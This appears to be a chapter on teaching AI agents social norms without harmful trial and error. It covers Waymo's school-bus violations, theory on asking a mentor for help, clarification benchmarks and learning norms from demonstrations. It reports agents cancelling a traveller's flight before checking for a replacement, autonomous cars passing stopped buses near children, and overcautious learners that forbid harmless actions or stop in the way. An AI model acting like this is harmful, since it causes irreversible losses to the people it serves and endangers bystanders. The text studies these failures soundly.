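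For weeks, hardly anyone noticed that Waymo's self-driving cars were illegally passing school buses in Austin. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the school district's bus drivers had reported nothing, and the district found the violations only when it reviewed its camera footage after news of a similar incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the regulator also learned of the Atlanta incident from the media. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and the regulator judged it highly likely that there had been earlier cases.

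Ticketing the cars took a lot of work. Every bus carries several cameras, a contractor's staff filter the footage, school police review what is left, and the district mails a citation to the vehicle's owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), drawing on a Reuters report, gives the fine as $300 per ticket. At that price, the 24 violations Austin had counted by mid-January 2026 would have cost Waymo at most $7,200. In one of them, a student was still in the road when the car drove past, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo.

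Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. The district's letter and its later count allow a rough comparison:

| Period | State of the fix | Violations in Austin | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late August to 5 November 2025 | Not yet installed | 14 | 1.3 |
| 5 to 20 November | Being installed, then complete | 5 | 2.3 |
| 20 November to mid-January 2026 | Complete | 5 | 0.6 |

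The rate seems to have fallen by about half after the fix, but the numbers are small, and the last period includes the school holidays. The violations didn't stop, and in November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after the fix. But the faulty release was on the road for about three months and the corrected software for almost a year, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if the weekly rate had halved. The total number of incidents would help settle this, but the regulator is keeping it confidential.

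At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, also reports that five other vehicles passed the stopped bus.

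In the Waymo case, engineers studied logged violations, changed the software and sent the new version to the whole fleet. This was not exploration by an algorithm, because the cars did not pass buses to find out what would happen, and no car changed its own behaviour because of a ticket. Still, as with an exploring robot, other people bore the risk. Waymo learned how its software handled school buses while children were getting on and off them.

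A fleet should have a great advantage over human drivers because a lesson from one car can reach all the others. The district's assistant police chief told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people cited for passing a bus in the autumn term did not receive a second citation. Waymo received two dozen, though the comparison is harsh because its software drives many cars past many buses, while an individual driver may not meet another stopped bus for weeks. The district had issued more than 7,000 citations overall, so Waymo's cars accounted for a tiny share of the danger.

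Waymo's defence resembles the argument for testing. It told FOX 7 Austin that its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks, and its recall report lists no collisions from the school-bus fault. If that ratio also holds around schools, taking the cars off the road could expose children to worse drivers. In November the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The assistant chief said that Waymo declined and disagreed with the district's risk assessment. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district asked again after the violation on 12 January. Waymo says that it has received no citations since March 2026.

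## Violations that cannot be undone, and asking for help

Waymo had time to change its software before the school-bus fault killed any children. An *irreversible violation* does damage that later good behaviour cannot make up for. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. The usual guarantees therefore offer little protection to a customer whose hip the robot might break.

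### Why a falling average does not protect people

Theorists usually aim for *sublinear regret*, which means total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average per step falls towards zero. Suppose each point of regret stands for one person wronged, and the total grows as the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps the robot has wronged 100 people, or one per 100 steps. After a million steps the average has fallen to one per 1,000 steps, but the robot has now wronged 1,000 people. The shop might decide the learning was worth it if each person had only lost a place in a queue, but the falling average would not justify the harm if each had broken a hip.

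*Subconstant regret* is a much stronger requirement. The total regret, not just the average, must shrink towards zero as the planned number of steps $T$ grows. $T$ is the length of the whole job, so the requirement compares longer jobs with shorter ones. The running total of harm can't go down during a job, but a designer who knows that a robot will work for ten years can make it more careful from the first day than a robot that will work for a week.

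The robot has to be extremely careful because chances of safety multiply. If each step has a 0.999 chance of passing without disaster, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Making each step ten times safer doesn't reduce the overall risk if the robot also takes ten times as many steps. For a 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps safely, the risk per step has to be about one in 100,000.

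### Heaven or Hell

No learner can meet this standard by trial and error alone. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate why with their "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which.

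Suppose the agent picks the first action with probability $p$. If that action leads to Hell, the agent ends up there with probability $p$. If the second action leads there instead, the probability is $1-p$. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so no strategy can guarantee a better than even chance of avoiding Hell. The robot that had to try the left-hand door to learn whether customers minded was in a similar position, but it could apologise and use the other door from then on.

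Some theorists have aimed for *asymptotic optimality*, which requires an agent to eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent stuck in a trap where every action is equally bad meets this requirement, because it has no better option. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case one of them contains a high reward.

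In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that are certain to become optimal in any computable environment. They proved that if such an agent's actual environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. The event could be the agent's own destruction, as in the title, or a robot breaking a customer's hip. The theorem concerns idealised agents that run forever, so it does not predict what will happen in a supermarket. But it is a strong reason, in places where some things must never happen, not to tell a machine to explore until it is optimal.

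An agent could also do nothing when in doubt. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that either follows an existing policy, which may lose any amount, or abstains and gets zero. They assume that the policy works well in familiar conditions and that its results change gradually as conditions become less familiar. Their algorithm acts only when conditions are familiar enough, and it achieves sublinear regret if the situations are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if every situation is very unfamiliar, because the agent can't find out whether acting would be worthwhile without risking an enormous loss.

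Standing still can also do harm. A robot that stops on a wheelchair ramp because it is unsure what to do blocks the way for people who need the ramp.

### Adding a mentor

An agent could solve the Heaven or Hell problem by asking a single question, if it could ask someone who knew the answer. Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a *mentor*, a supervisor who shows it what to do. Mentee is more likely to defer when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. But it has to maintain probabilities over a vast set of possible worlds, which is rarely practical.

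Plaut and colleagues avoid this in their 2024 model. In each round $t$ the agent observes an *input* $x_t$, a list of $n$ numbers describing its situation, such as how many people are waiting and how close the nearest one is. It then either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor for help. If it asks, it sees and takes the action $\pi^m(x_t)$ given by the mentor's policy. The mentor helps only on request, unlike a customer whose behaviour the robot copies unprompted or an overseer who vetoes its actions.

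Every action has a *payoff* $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ between 0 and 1, the chance of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe here means any irreparable harm, and the researchers' examples include vehicle crashes and discriminatory sentencing. The agent never sees the payoffs, which is realistic. A robot that squeezes past an old man without touching him finds out that nothing happened, but not whether the risk was one in ten or one in ten thousand.

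Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole job. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t\big(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

If the mentor would get through the job safely with probability 0.999 and the agent with probability 0.98, the regret is 0.019. The researchers want an agent whose expected regret goes to zero as $T$ grows, and which asks for help on a shrinking share of rounds.

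The agent also needs some way to tell when it can do without asking. For this the researchers assume *local generalisation*: what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, there is a number $L$ such that for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The left side is the extra risk from using the mentor's answer for $x'$ in situation $x$. The right side is $L$ times the distance between the two situations. If $L$ is 0.02 and the situations are 0.1 apart, using that answer adds at most 0.002 to the risk. The agent doesn't need to know $L$.

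### When asking is not enough

Even with all this, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can't be safe in general if it asks for help on a vanishing share of rounds. In the worst case, its expected regret approaches 1 as $T$ grows, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof uses a world full of small, unrelated rules. In a numerical version, an agent asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds, and the situations it faces are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. The line is divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin toss for each decides which of two actions is right there. With $L = 1$, the risk from the wrong action is at most one in 20,000 and averages one in 40,000. Learning which action is right in one section tells the agent nothing about the others.

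The agent's questions cover at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest it has to guess, so it gets about 450,000 rounds wrong, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is roughly

$$e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000} = e^{-11.25} \approx \frac{1}{77{,}000}$$

A shop where every patch of floor had its own arbitrary custom would be like this. Real norms are often arbitrary, but customers learn them, so they must follow more of a pattern.

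### When asking works

The positive result requires such a pattern. The agent starts with a class of candidate policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to learn. The researchers use two standard measures of simplicity.

The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of rules of the form "never go closer to a person than $d$ metres", where the robot doesn't know $d$, has VC dimension 1. Such a rule can allow or forbid any single distance, but it can't allow 1 metre and forbid 2, and any other two distances have the same restriction.

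The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing situations one at a time. It is infinite for the distance rules, because the adversary can keep choosing the midpoint of the range that is still uncertain and declare the learner wrong every time.

The result holds if the Littlestone dimension is finite. It also holds if only the VC dimension is finite, as with the distance rules, provided that the inputs are *smoothed*, meaning that they vary at random and don't concentrate too heavily on any small range. Shoppers generally satisfy this condition because they don't seek out the exact distance at which the robot is least certain. Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of asking for help both go to zero as $T$ grows.

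The algorithm works as follows:

1. The robot gives every candidate policy a weight, using a finite set of stand-ins if there are infinitely many.
2. On a small random share of rounds it asks the mentor whatever the situation, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have answered differently.
3. On the other rounds it draws a policy at random, favouring those with higher weights, and looks up what that policy would do.
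4. It then searches its record for a similar situation in which the mentor took *that same action*. If it finds one that is close enough, it acts. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor does, and adds the answer to its record.

Suppose the robot has drawn a policy under which it would go ahead to the till. It has to find a similar occasion on which the mentor went ahead, since one on which the mentor waited doesn't count in favour of going. The weights limit how many mistakes the robot makes, and the search limits how dangerous each one can be. By local generalisation, each mistake adds to the total risk by at most $L$ times the distance that counts as close enough. The researchers shrink that distance as $T$ grows, fast enough for the total risk to go to zero.

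The robot asks a lot of questions, though. With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the paper's settings make it ask at random on 10% of rounds. That is 100,000 questions, not counting those it asks because a situation is unfamiliar. With a billion rounds, the share falls to about 3%.

### Environments without resets

The 2024 model judges the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it leaves out a common failure in which the agent's own actions put it in a situation the mentor would never have entered. For example, once the robot has steered a wide trolley into a crowded aisle, the mentor can only suggest the least bad way out.

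The 2025 paper covers the case where each action affects the next state, the agent cannot return from some states, and nobody resets it. Plaut and colleagues define regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and comparing their total rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the mentor goes to Heaven while the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is nearly $T$.

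They prove that an agent's regret in this setting is at most $T+1$ times its regret in the catastrophe-avoidance model (using a version that adds up the losses in safety instead of multiplying the chances). The factor is $T+1$ because one mistake can affect every later step. If the agent's regret in the catastrophe-avoidance model is subconstant, the product grows more slowly than $T$, so the agent achieves sublinear regret even though some of its possible mistakes are permanent. It also needs help less and less often.

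The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions $n$ increases. Both the regret and the number of questions have upper bounds that grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The table shows what this gives for a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing the situation | Bound on questions | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
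| 5 | 316,000 | 32% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% |

With ten numbers, bringing the share down to 1% would take $10^{44}$ steps, which at one step per second is far longer than the age of the universe. These are worst-case bounds, so a real robot might need far fewer questions. The researchers accept that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent an initial set of examples so that it doesn't have to ask about the whole space of situations.

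### Whose norms the mentor knows

The theorems compare the agent with its mentor, so they guarantee other people only as much protection as the mentor would give them. Suppose the mentor is a shop manager who is happy for the robot to go to the front of the queue because it saves the shop time. A robot that always does what she would do has zero regret, but the customers are no better off than if it had never asked. Plaut and colleagues say that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to abandon the application. That is sound advice for surgery, where we know roughly who the experts are, but it is harder to follow for the customs of a shop that the robot's maker has never visited.

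A well-meaning mentor can also be wrong about the facts. The Waymo assistant who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus was in effect a mentor. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, includes a milder example. An agent asked four simulated users which year a request referred to, and they all said 2025 or 2026, although the website only had data for 2024. The agent failed all four times, but it succeeded on the original request, where it asked nothing.

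The robot could instead ask the people its action would affect. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes SocialBot, an agent that answers questions about its users in Microsoft Teams. Users tell it their own privacy norms in ordinary language. Karli, for example, tells it that it must share what she likes about AI, and it applies her norms when a colleague asks what she likes. This works because the people with a stake in Karli's privacy, chiefly Karli, are in the conversation. The man at the back of a supermarket queue isn't in a conversation with the robot, and asking everyone in the queue would itself hold them up.

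### Similar situations, opposite norms

Local generalisation is an assumption about harm, so it can hold even though norms often have sharp edges. A robot that takes eleven items through a ten-item lane breaks the norm but does very little harm. A stopped school bus is a more serious problem for the assumption. A driver may pass the bus when its stop arm is folded in, but passing when the arm is out could kill a child, and the two situations look nearly identical in a camera image.

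In a similar example from medicine, Plaut and colleagues note that a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. They argue that if the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description of the situation would treat the two spots as very different. Likewise, engineers can give the stop arm a lot of weight when the car compares two buses, because they know the law. They can't do this for a custom that nobody has told them about. The robot may then ask about a Tuesday, get a correct answer, and apply it without asking again on a Wednesday, when the regulars do things differently.

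The 2024 paper proves that without the assumption of local generalisation, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of rounds again faces near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. This is true even when the inputs are uniformly random and the mentor's policy is simply to do one thing inside a single interval and another outside it.

### The cost of a question

The theory only counts how many questions the robot asks. If staff took ten seconds to answer each of its 100,000 questions, they would spend 278 hours answering, or about seven working weeks. Customers would also spend some of that time standing behind the robot while it waited for a reply.

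*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) proposes a way for an assistant to decide when to ask a question. The assistant estimates how much the answer would improve its action, and asks if that outweighs the burden of asking. It also considers whether the user could correct a mistake afterwards. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the robot is about to do the wrong thing, and asking takes one minute. If a customer could fix the mistake in two minutes, acting without asking loses 0.2 minutes on average, so the robot should act. If the mistake would lose somebody an hour that they couldn't recover, acting loses six minutes on average, so the robot should ask. The calculation protects bystanders only if it includes their lost time, and it needs a sensible estimate of the chance of a mistake, which is hard to make for an unfamiliar norm.

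One mentor will often look after several machines. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that share a person who is only sometimes available and can answer one question at a time. Each agent can ask, search old records for the answer, or get on with work that doesn't depend on it. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since the reply can arrive while it is busy. The researchers also show that no rule that treats each agent separately can be optimal, because every question delays another agent's. Their method for coordinating the agents cut total cost, which counts task delays, searches and the mentor's time, by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. They assume that every answer is correct, and they don't count delays to bystanders, such as people stuck behind a robot that has stopped in a narrow aisle to wait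 for an answer.

### Whether current agents ask

According to the theorems, an agent should ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar. Language-model agents have no such rule built in, so whether they ask depends on their training and instructions. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each. An agent had to notice each gap as it worked and ask a simulated colleague a precise question about it. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the facts, but only 39% when it had to ask for them.

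Newer agents are much better at this. On the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38 out of 100, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77, and the top model, Muse Wonder 1.0, scores 80.

Instructions also affect how often agents ask for help and how often they succeed. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) told agents that they must ask questions and would fail if they didn't. The success rate of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from 7% to 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The same wording raised the success rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to only 12%.

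Agents still waste many of their questions. In *PersonaCUABench*, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23% of its attempts at information-finding tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. The models asked 609 questions in total. Only 24% were about something the user had left out, and more than half were about something the user had already told them.

Asking for help can prevent an irreversible violation only if the agent asks before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version was safe to carry out and the other contained a single flaw that should have made the agent refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents noticed the problem only after acting. When told to cancel a flight and rebook on the next one,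 they cancelled before checking for a suitable seat, found there was none, and only then told the traveller, who no longer had a flight. These models are several months old, and newer ones may do better. But improvement isn't guaranteed, because skill at the tasks was largely unrelated to knowing when to stop.

### Messages and hints from the people affected

People often say something or look annoyed without the robot asking. Tzeng and colleagues built a framework called Nest to find out whether such reactions can partly substitute for punishment. They simulated a pandemic among 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start. The agents moved between home, a park, a café and a clinic, and learned by Q-learning. The norm was that infected agents should stay out of public places, and healthy agents could sanction violators by forcing them into quarantine.

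The researchers compared five societies. In one, nobody reacted to anything. In each of the other four, an agent had a 38% overall chance of getting a reaction, but the mix of reactions differed. The learner treated a message (a "tell") as half as bad as a real sanction, and a hint as less bad than a message.

| Society | Sanctions | Other reactions | Infected agents at home | Vaccinated | Died |
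|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reactions | 0% | none | 61% | 82% | 41% |
| Sanctions only | 38% | none | 96% | 37% | 20% |
| With messages | 20% | 18% | 95% | 35% | 21% |
| With expressed emotions | 20% | 18% | 95% | 33% | 29% |
| With hints (Nest) | 20% | 18% | 99% | 94% | 2% |

When messages replaced nearly half of the sanctions, infected agents stayed at home about as often, and about as many agents died. The researchers set the sanction rates themselves, so the finding is that the norm took hold even at the lower rate. That is encouraging for the supermarket, where a customer may be willing to say "there's a queue" to a robot but unwilling to block its way.

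The society with hints did far better than the others, but it's hard to know how much the hints contributed. Each cold look gave its agents both an immediate unpleasant feeling and a warning about the future, while a message gave only the warning. The feeling alone didn't help, since the society with expressed emotions had more deaths than the one with sanctions only. Vaccination, which no norm required at the start, may also account for much of the low death toll.

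Reactions are also easier to read in the simulation than in real life, because every agent can interpret the others' messages and hints, and nobody lies. But even in Nest, others turn cold only after an infected agent has walked into the café, when the people inside have already breathed the same air.

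## Learning norms by watching others

*Vicarious evidence is* what an agent can learn from other people's behaviour and from the sanctions they receive. In the simulated pandemic, an infected agent learned that it was unwelcome in the café by going in. It could have learned this without infecting anyone by watching from outside as someone else got a cold reception. Similarly, if a teenager pushes into the supermarket queue and a customer tells him off, the robot can learn from the rebuke without pushing in too.

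*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats teaching norms to people other than the one sanctioned as one of the main functions of sanctions. On its account, a sanction signals what is normative to everyone who sees it or later hears about it through gossip.

The Q-learning robot can't use any of this, because only sanctions against the robot itself count towards its penalty. If it watched customers at the tills tell off forty teenagers for pushing in, its own penalty entry for pushing in would still be zero. To learn by watching, it needs a way to turn what happens to other people into expectations about its own actions. Humans do this readily. Most human participants in Li and colleagues' experiments said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching and on their own violations, whereas the language models learned mostly from their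 own violations.

### Doing only what others have done

Scheutz and Little propose a very cautious way to learn from other people's conduct. The robot watches people who follow the norms, and sorts the actions available in each state by a simple rule:

- If it has seen only one action in that state, the action is obligatory.
- If it has seen several, all of them are permitted.
- Any action it has not seen there is forbidden, unless it has instructions or evidence to the contrary.

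Suppose the robot watches two shoppers walk from the entrance to the baskets. The first goes north twice and then east. The second goes around a display of tinned tomatoes, which takes five moves instead of three. The letters in the table stand for the squares they cross.

| Square | First shopper | Second shopper | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | North | East | North or east |
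| A | North | – | North only |
| B | East | – | East only |
| C | – | East | East only |
| D | – | North | North only |
| E | – | North | North only |
| F | – | West | West only |
| Baskets | Pick one up | Pick one up | Pick one up |

The algorithm goes through the moves one at a time. After the first shopper, every square she used has one obligatory action, including north at the entrance. Then the second shopper leaves the entrance heading east. Both shoppers follow the same norms, so north can't be obligatory. The algorithm reclassifies north as permitted and marks east as permitted too. The second shopper's next four squares are new, so each gets an obligatory action. Both shoppers pick up a basket, so picking one up stays obligatory.

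The robot now has only one decision to learn, whether to go north or east at the entrance, and it can use Q-learning for this. Each step loses 1 point, so it will find that going north loses 3 points and going east loses 5. It may still explore with the epsilon-greedy rule, but it will choose randomly only among permitted actions. It no longer has a 2% chance per step of shoving someone at random, because it has never seen a shopper shove anyone.

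### How well it worked

Scheutz and Little tested the method on this basket task in a simulated supermarket of 437 squares. Of these, 88 were either inaccessible or next to the baskets, where the task ended. After 1,000 demonstrations, the learner had a single obligatory action in 278 of the other 349 squares. In the remaining 71, it either had a choice of actions or had never seen anybody there. The learner fetched the basket nearly every time from the start of training, while an ordinary Q-learner took about 1,500 episodes to become reliable. The learner committed no violations during training or afterwards.

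By contrast, an ordinary Q-learner began with more than 50 violations per episode. But it had a harder task, buying everything on a shopping list, so the difference doesn't measure exactly how many violations the method prevented in the basket-fetching task.

The demonstrator was another Q-learner, which had lost points for each violation over 2,500 training episodes, so an earlier agent had already done the trial and error. In a real shop the demonstrators would be customers, most of whom learned to queue as children. The robot would benefit from the mistakes they made while learning, which other people had to put up with.

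But real customers sometimes break norms, and the algorithm doesn't count how often it sees an action. If one customer in 200 pushes in, a robot that watches 1,000 customers has a more than 99% chance of seeing it happen. If it does, it will record pushing in as permitted in that state, however many people waited.

The method also assumes a deterministic world, in which every action has its intended result. If a child bumps the robot onto a square that no demonstrator has used, every action there is unobserved and therefore forbidden, including standing still. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that the robot would then have no guidance. It could try actions until it got back to a familiar square, but then it would be exploring again. They suggest the robot might instead consult a general AI model or fall back on broader rules.

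Another limitation is that the robot's description of a state in the basket task included only its own position. If the robot has learned that it must go north from square A, it must do so even when a man is standing in the square to the north. Adding people's positions would solve this, but it would multiply the number of states, and the robot would need to see somebody act in each of them.

Scheutz and Little's second algorithm looks for broader rules that might apply in other shops. It compares trajectories at the squares they share and records what has changed between one shared square and the next. From two shopping trips, one for chicken and one for lettuce, it inferred that a shopper must at some point get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Paying is certainly a norm, but getting a basket is just convenient, since a customer who wants one lettuce can carry it to the till.

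### When unobserved means forbidden

Under the rule that unobserved actions are forbidden, the robot never shoves anyone, and nobody has to demonstrate a shove to teach it not to. But the rule also forbids a lot of harmless behaviour. In the example, the robot isn't allowed to turn back at square A, although nobody would object if it did. This caution is a problem if it stops the robot from doing its job.

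People are more flexible about gaps in what they have learned. Those who learn from examples of what is permitted tend to assume everything else is forbidden, while those who learn from prohibitions tend to assume everything else is allowed.

A learner can forbid fewer actions by considering what the demonstrators gave up. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) looks for actions that would have earned an expert a high reward but that the expert didn't take. If no customers walk to the front of the queue, even though it would save them five minutes, there is probably a norm against it. If they don't visit the fish aisle, that is much weaker evidence of a norm, since people who don't want fish gain nothing by going there.

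Even so, Kim and colleagues warn that such methods typically forbid everything the expert didn't do. Many constraints fit the same demonstrations, including one that bans every place the expert never went. They propose watching experts do several tasks that share the same constraints. For example, someone buying fish shows that the fish aisle is open to shoppers, even if everyone fetching a basket avoids it.

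This narrows the ban but doesn't make it exact. Kim and colleagues show that recovering a general constraint exactly would require as many suitably different experts as there are combinations of state and action, which is 2,185 for 437 squares and five actions. They therefore aim for a constraint that keeps the agent safe while it does its tasks, even if it doesn't exactly match the true one.

They contrast their approach with a method by Lindner and others that treats any unseen behaviour as unsafe and lets the learner only combine the safe trajectories it has watched. That method can be used without knowing what the expert was trying to achieve, but the learner may do very badly at a new task.

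Many methods for learning constraints from demonstrations still require the agent to explore, so it may violate a constraint while learning it. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by using only safe demonstrations. The method first learns a model of how the world responds to actions. It then uses the model to generate slightly altered versions of each demonstration that would have earned more reward, and treats these as probable violations because the expert didn't choose them despite the higher reward. In simulated robot-control tasks, this led to safer behaviour than earlier methods that also learned from recorded data.

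In its basic form, the method requires knowing the reward that the expert was pursuing. That is reasonable for a robot arm, but shoppers' aims are harder to know. For example, a man who walks past the cheapest bread may just not like it.

Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used human demonstrations to teach unstated norms to an agent in a simulated burning warehouse. The agent's main goal was to spend time on a particular square, which could represent a task such as calling the fire brigade. In ten demonstrations, people mostly went to help lost workers and neglected that square. The agent learned a second reward from these demonstrations, using a network trained to distinguish human moves from the agent's own. With a suitable weight on each reward, the agent rescued workers while still pursuing its main goal.

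However, although the demonstrations saved the designer from writing the norm down, the agent still trained by trial and error for a million steps in the simulated warehouse. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to demonstrators with different priorities. Its agent also queried an expert, who chose between pairs of the agent's attempts. In a similar rescue task, 25 answers were enough to settle the trade-off during six million steps of training.

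### Weighing up possible rules

A learner that can be more or less confident in a rule can see one person jump a queue without concluding that queue-jumping is allowed. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, give their agents a list of candidate rules and a probability for each. The agents assume that other people pursue their own desires while following a shared set of norms. When somebody acts, an agent calculates how likely the action would have been if a rule were in force, and raises or lowers the rule's probability accordingly.

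For a rule $\nu$ and an observed action $a$, the update is Bayes' rule:

$$P(\nu \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \nu)\,P(\nu)}{P(a)}, \qquad P(a \mid \nu) \propto \exp\big(Q^{\nu}(s,a)\big)$$

$P(\nu)$ is the probability of the rule before the observation. $Q^{\nu}(s,a)$ is the value of the action to the person who took it if the rule is in force, including any discomfort at breaking it. The exponential makes better actions more likely without assuming that people always choose the best one.

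Suppose the robot has to infer whether there is a norm against pushing in. It estimates that reaching the till at once is worth 10 points to a customer and that reaching it after waiting is worth 9. If there is a norm, a customer who breaks it loses 3 points.

| | Value of pushing in | Value of waiting | Chance that a customer waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 10 | 9 | 27% |
| A norm against pushing in | 7 | 9 | 88% |

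The robot starts with a probability of 5% that the norm exists. After one customer waits, it becomes

$$\frac{0.88 \times 0.05}{0.88 \times 0.05 + 0.27 \times 0.95} \approx 0.15$$

The probability rises to 36% after the second customer waits, 65% after the third, 86% after the fourth and 95% after the fifth. If a sixth customer then pushes in, it falls to 76%, but it rises back above 95% after two more customers wait. The robot has learned the norm without breaking it or seeing anyone sanctioned.

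The same calculation can help the robot distinguish norms from convenience. If the robot knows that the baskets are just inside the left-hand door, it expects people to come in that way with or without a norm, so each customer who does hardly changes its estimate. If it doesn't know about the baskets, it will soon become confident of a norm that doesn't exist.

Oldenburg and Tan tested the method in a simulated world where agents picked apples beside a river. The apples grew more slowly as the river got dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including one that cleaners must clean the river once it is more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps. It gave each of 68 candidate rules a starting probability of 5% and accepted a rule once its probability reached 95%.

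The newcomer learned most of the five norms within those 300 steps, whereas comparable agents that learn norms by trial and error have needed millions. It learned faster partly because the designers had given it a reasonably accurate model of how its world worked and a list of norms that included the five true ones. Nobody could write such a list for an unfamiliar shop. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model might supply the starting probabilities.

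The 95% threshold could also cause trouble if an agent acts while it is still learning, because it ignores any rule it considers less than 95% likely. In the queue example, a robot that had watched only four customers would push in, although it already put the chance of a norm at 86%. The robot should either watch for longer or use a lower threshold when a rule is easy to follow and breaking it might hurt someone.

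### Finding norms that don't exist

The newcomer also accepted many rules that nobody was following. The table shows average results over repeated runs with all five norms in force.

| Share of the 300 steps | Share of the true norms it had accepted | Share of its accepted rules that were true |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 57% | 43% |
| 75% | 79% | 34% |
| 100% | 83% | 32% |

By the end, the newcomer had found about four of the five norms but had also accepted roughly nine rules that didn't exist. Watching for longer helped it find true norms, but also increased the share of its accepted rules that were false.

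Some of these errors came from assuming that anything that never happened was forbidden. The experienced agents cleaned the river regularly, so it rarely got very dirty, and the newcomer never saw them walking about when the river was in that state. It concluded that moving was forbidden whenever the river was more than 55% polluted. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". In the supermarket, staff might mop up every spill within a minute. The robot would then never see a customer walk past a large puddle, and it might infer a norm against it. If it obeyed that norm on a day when nobody had mopped, it would stop in the middle of the aisle.

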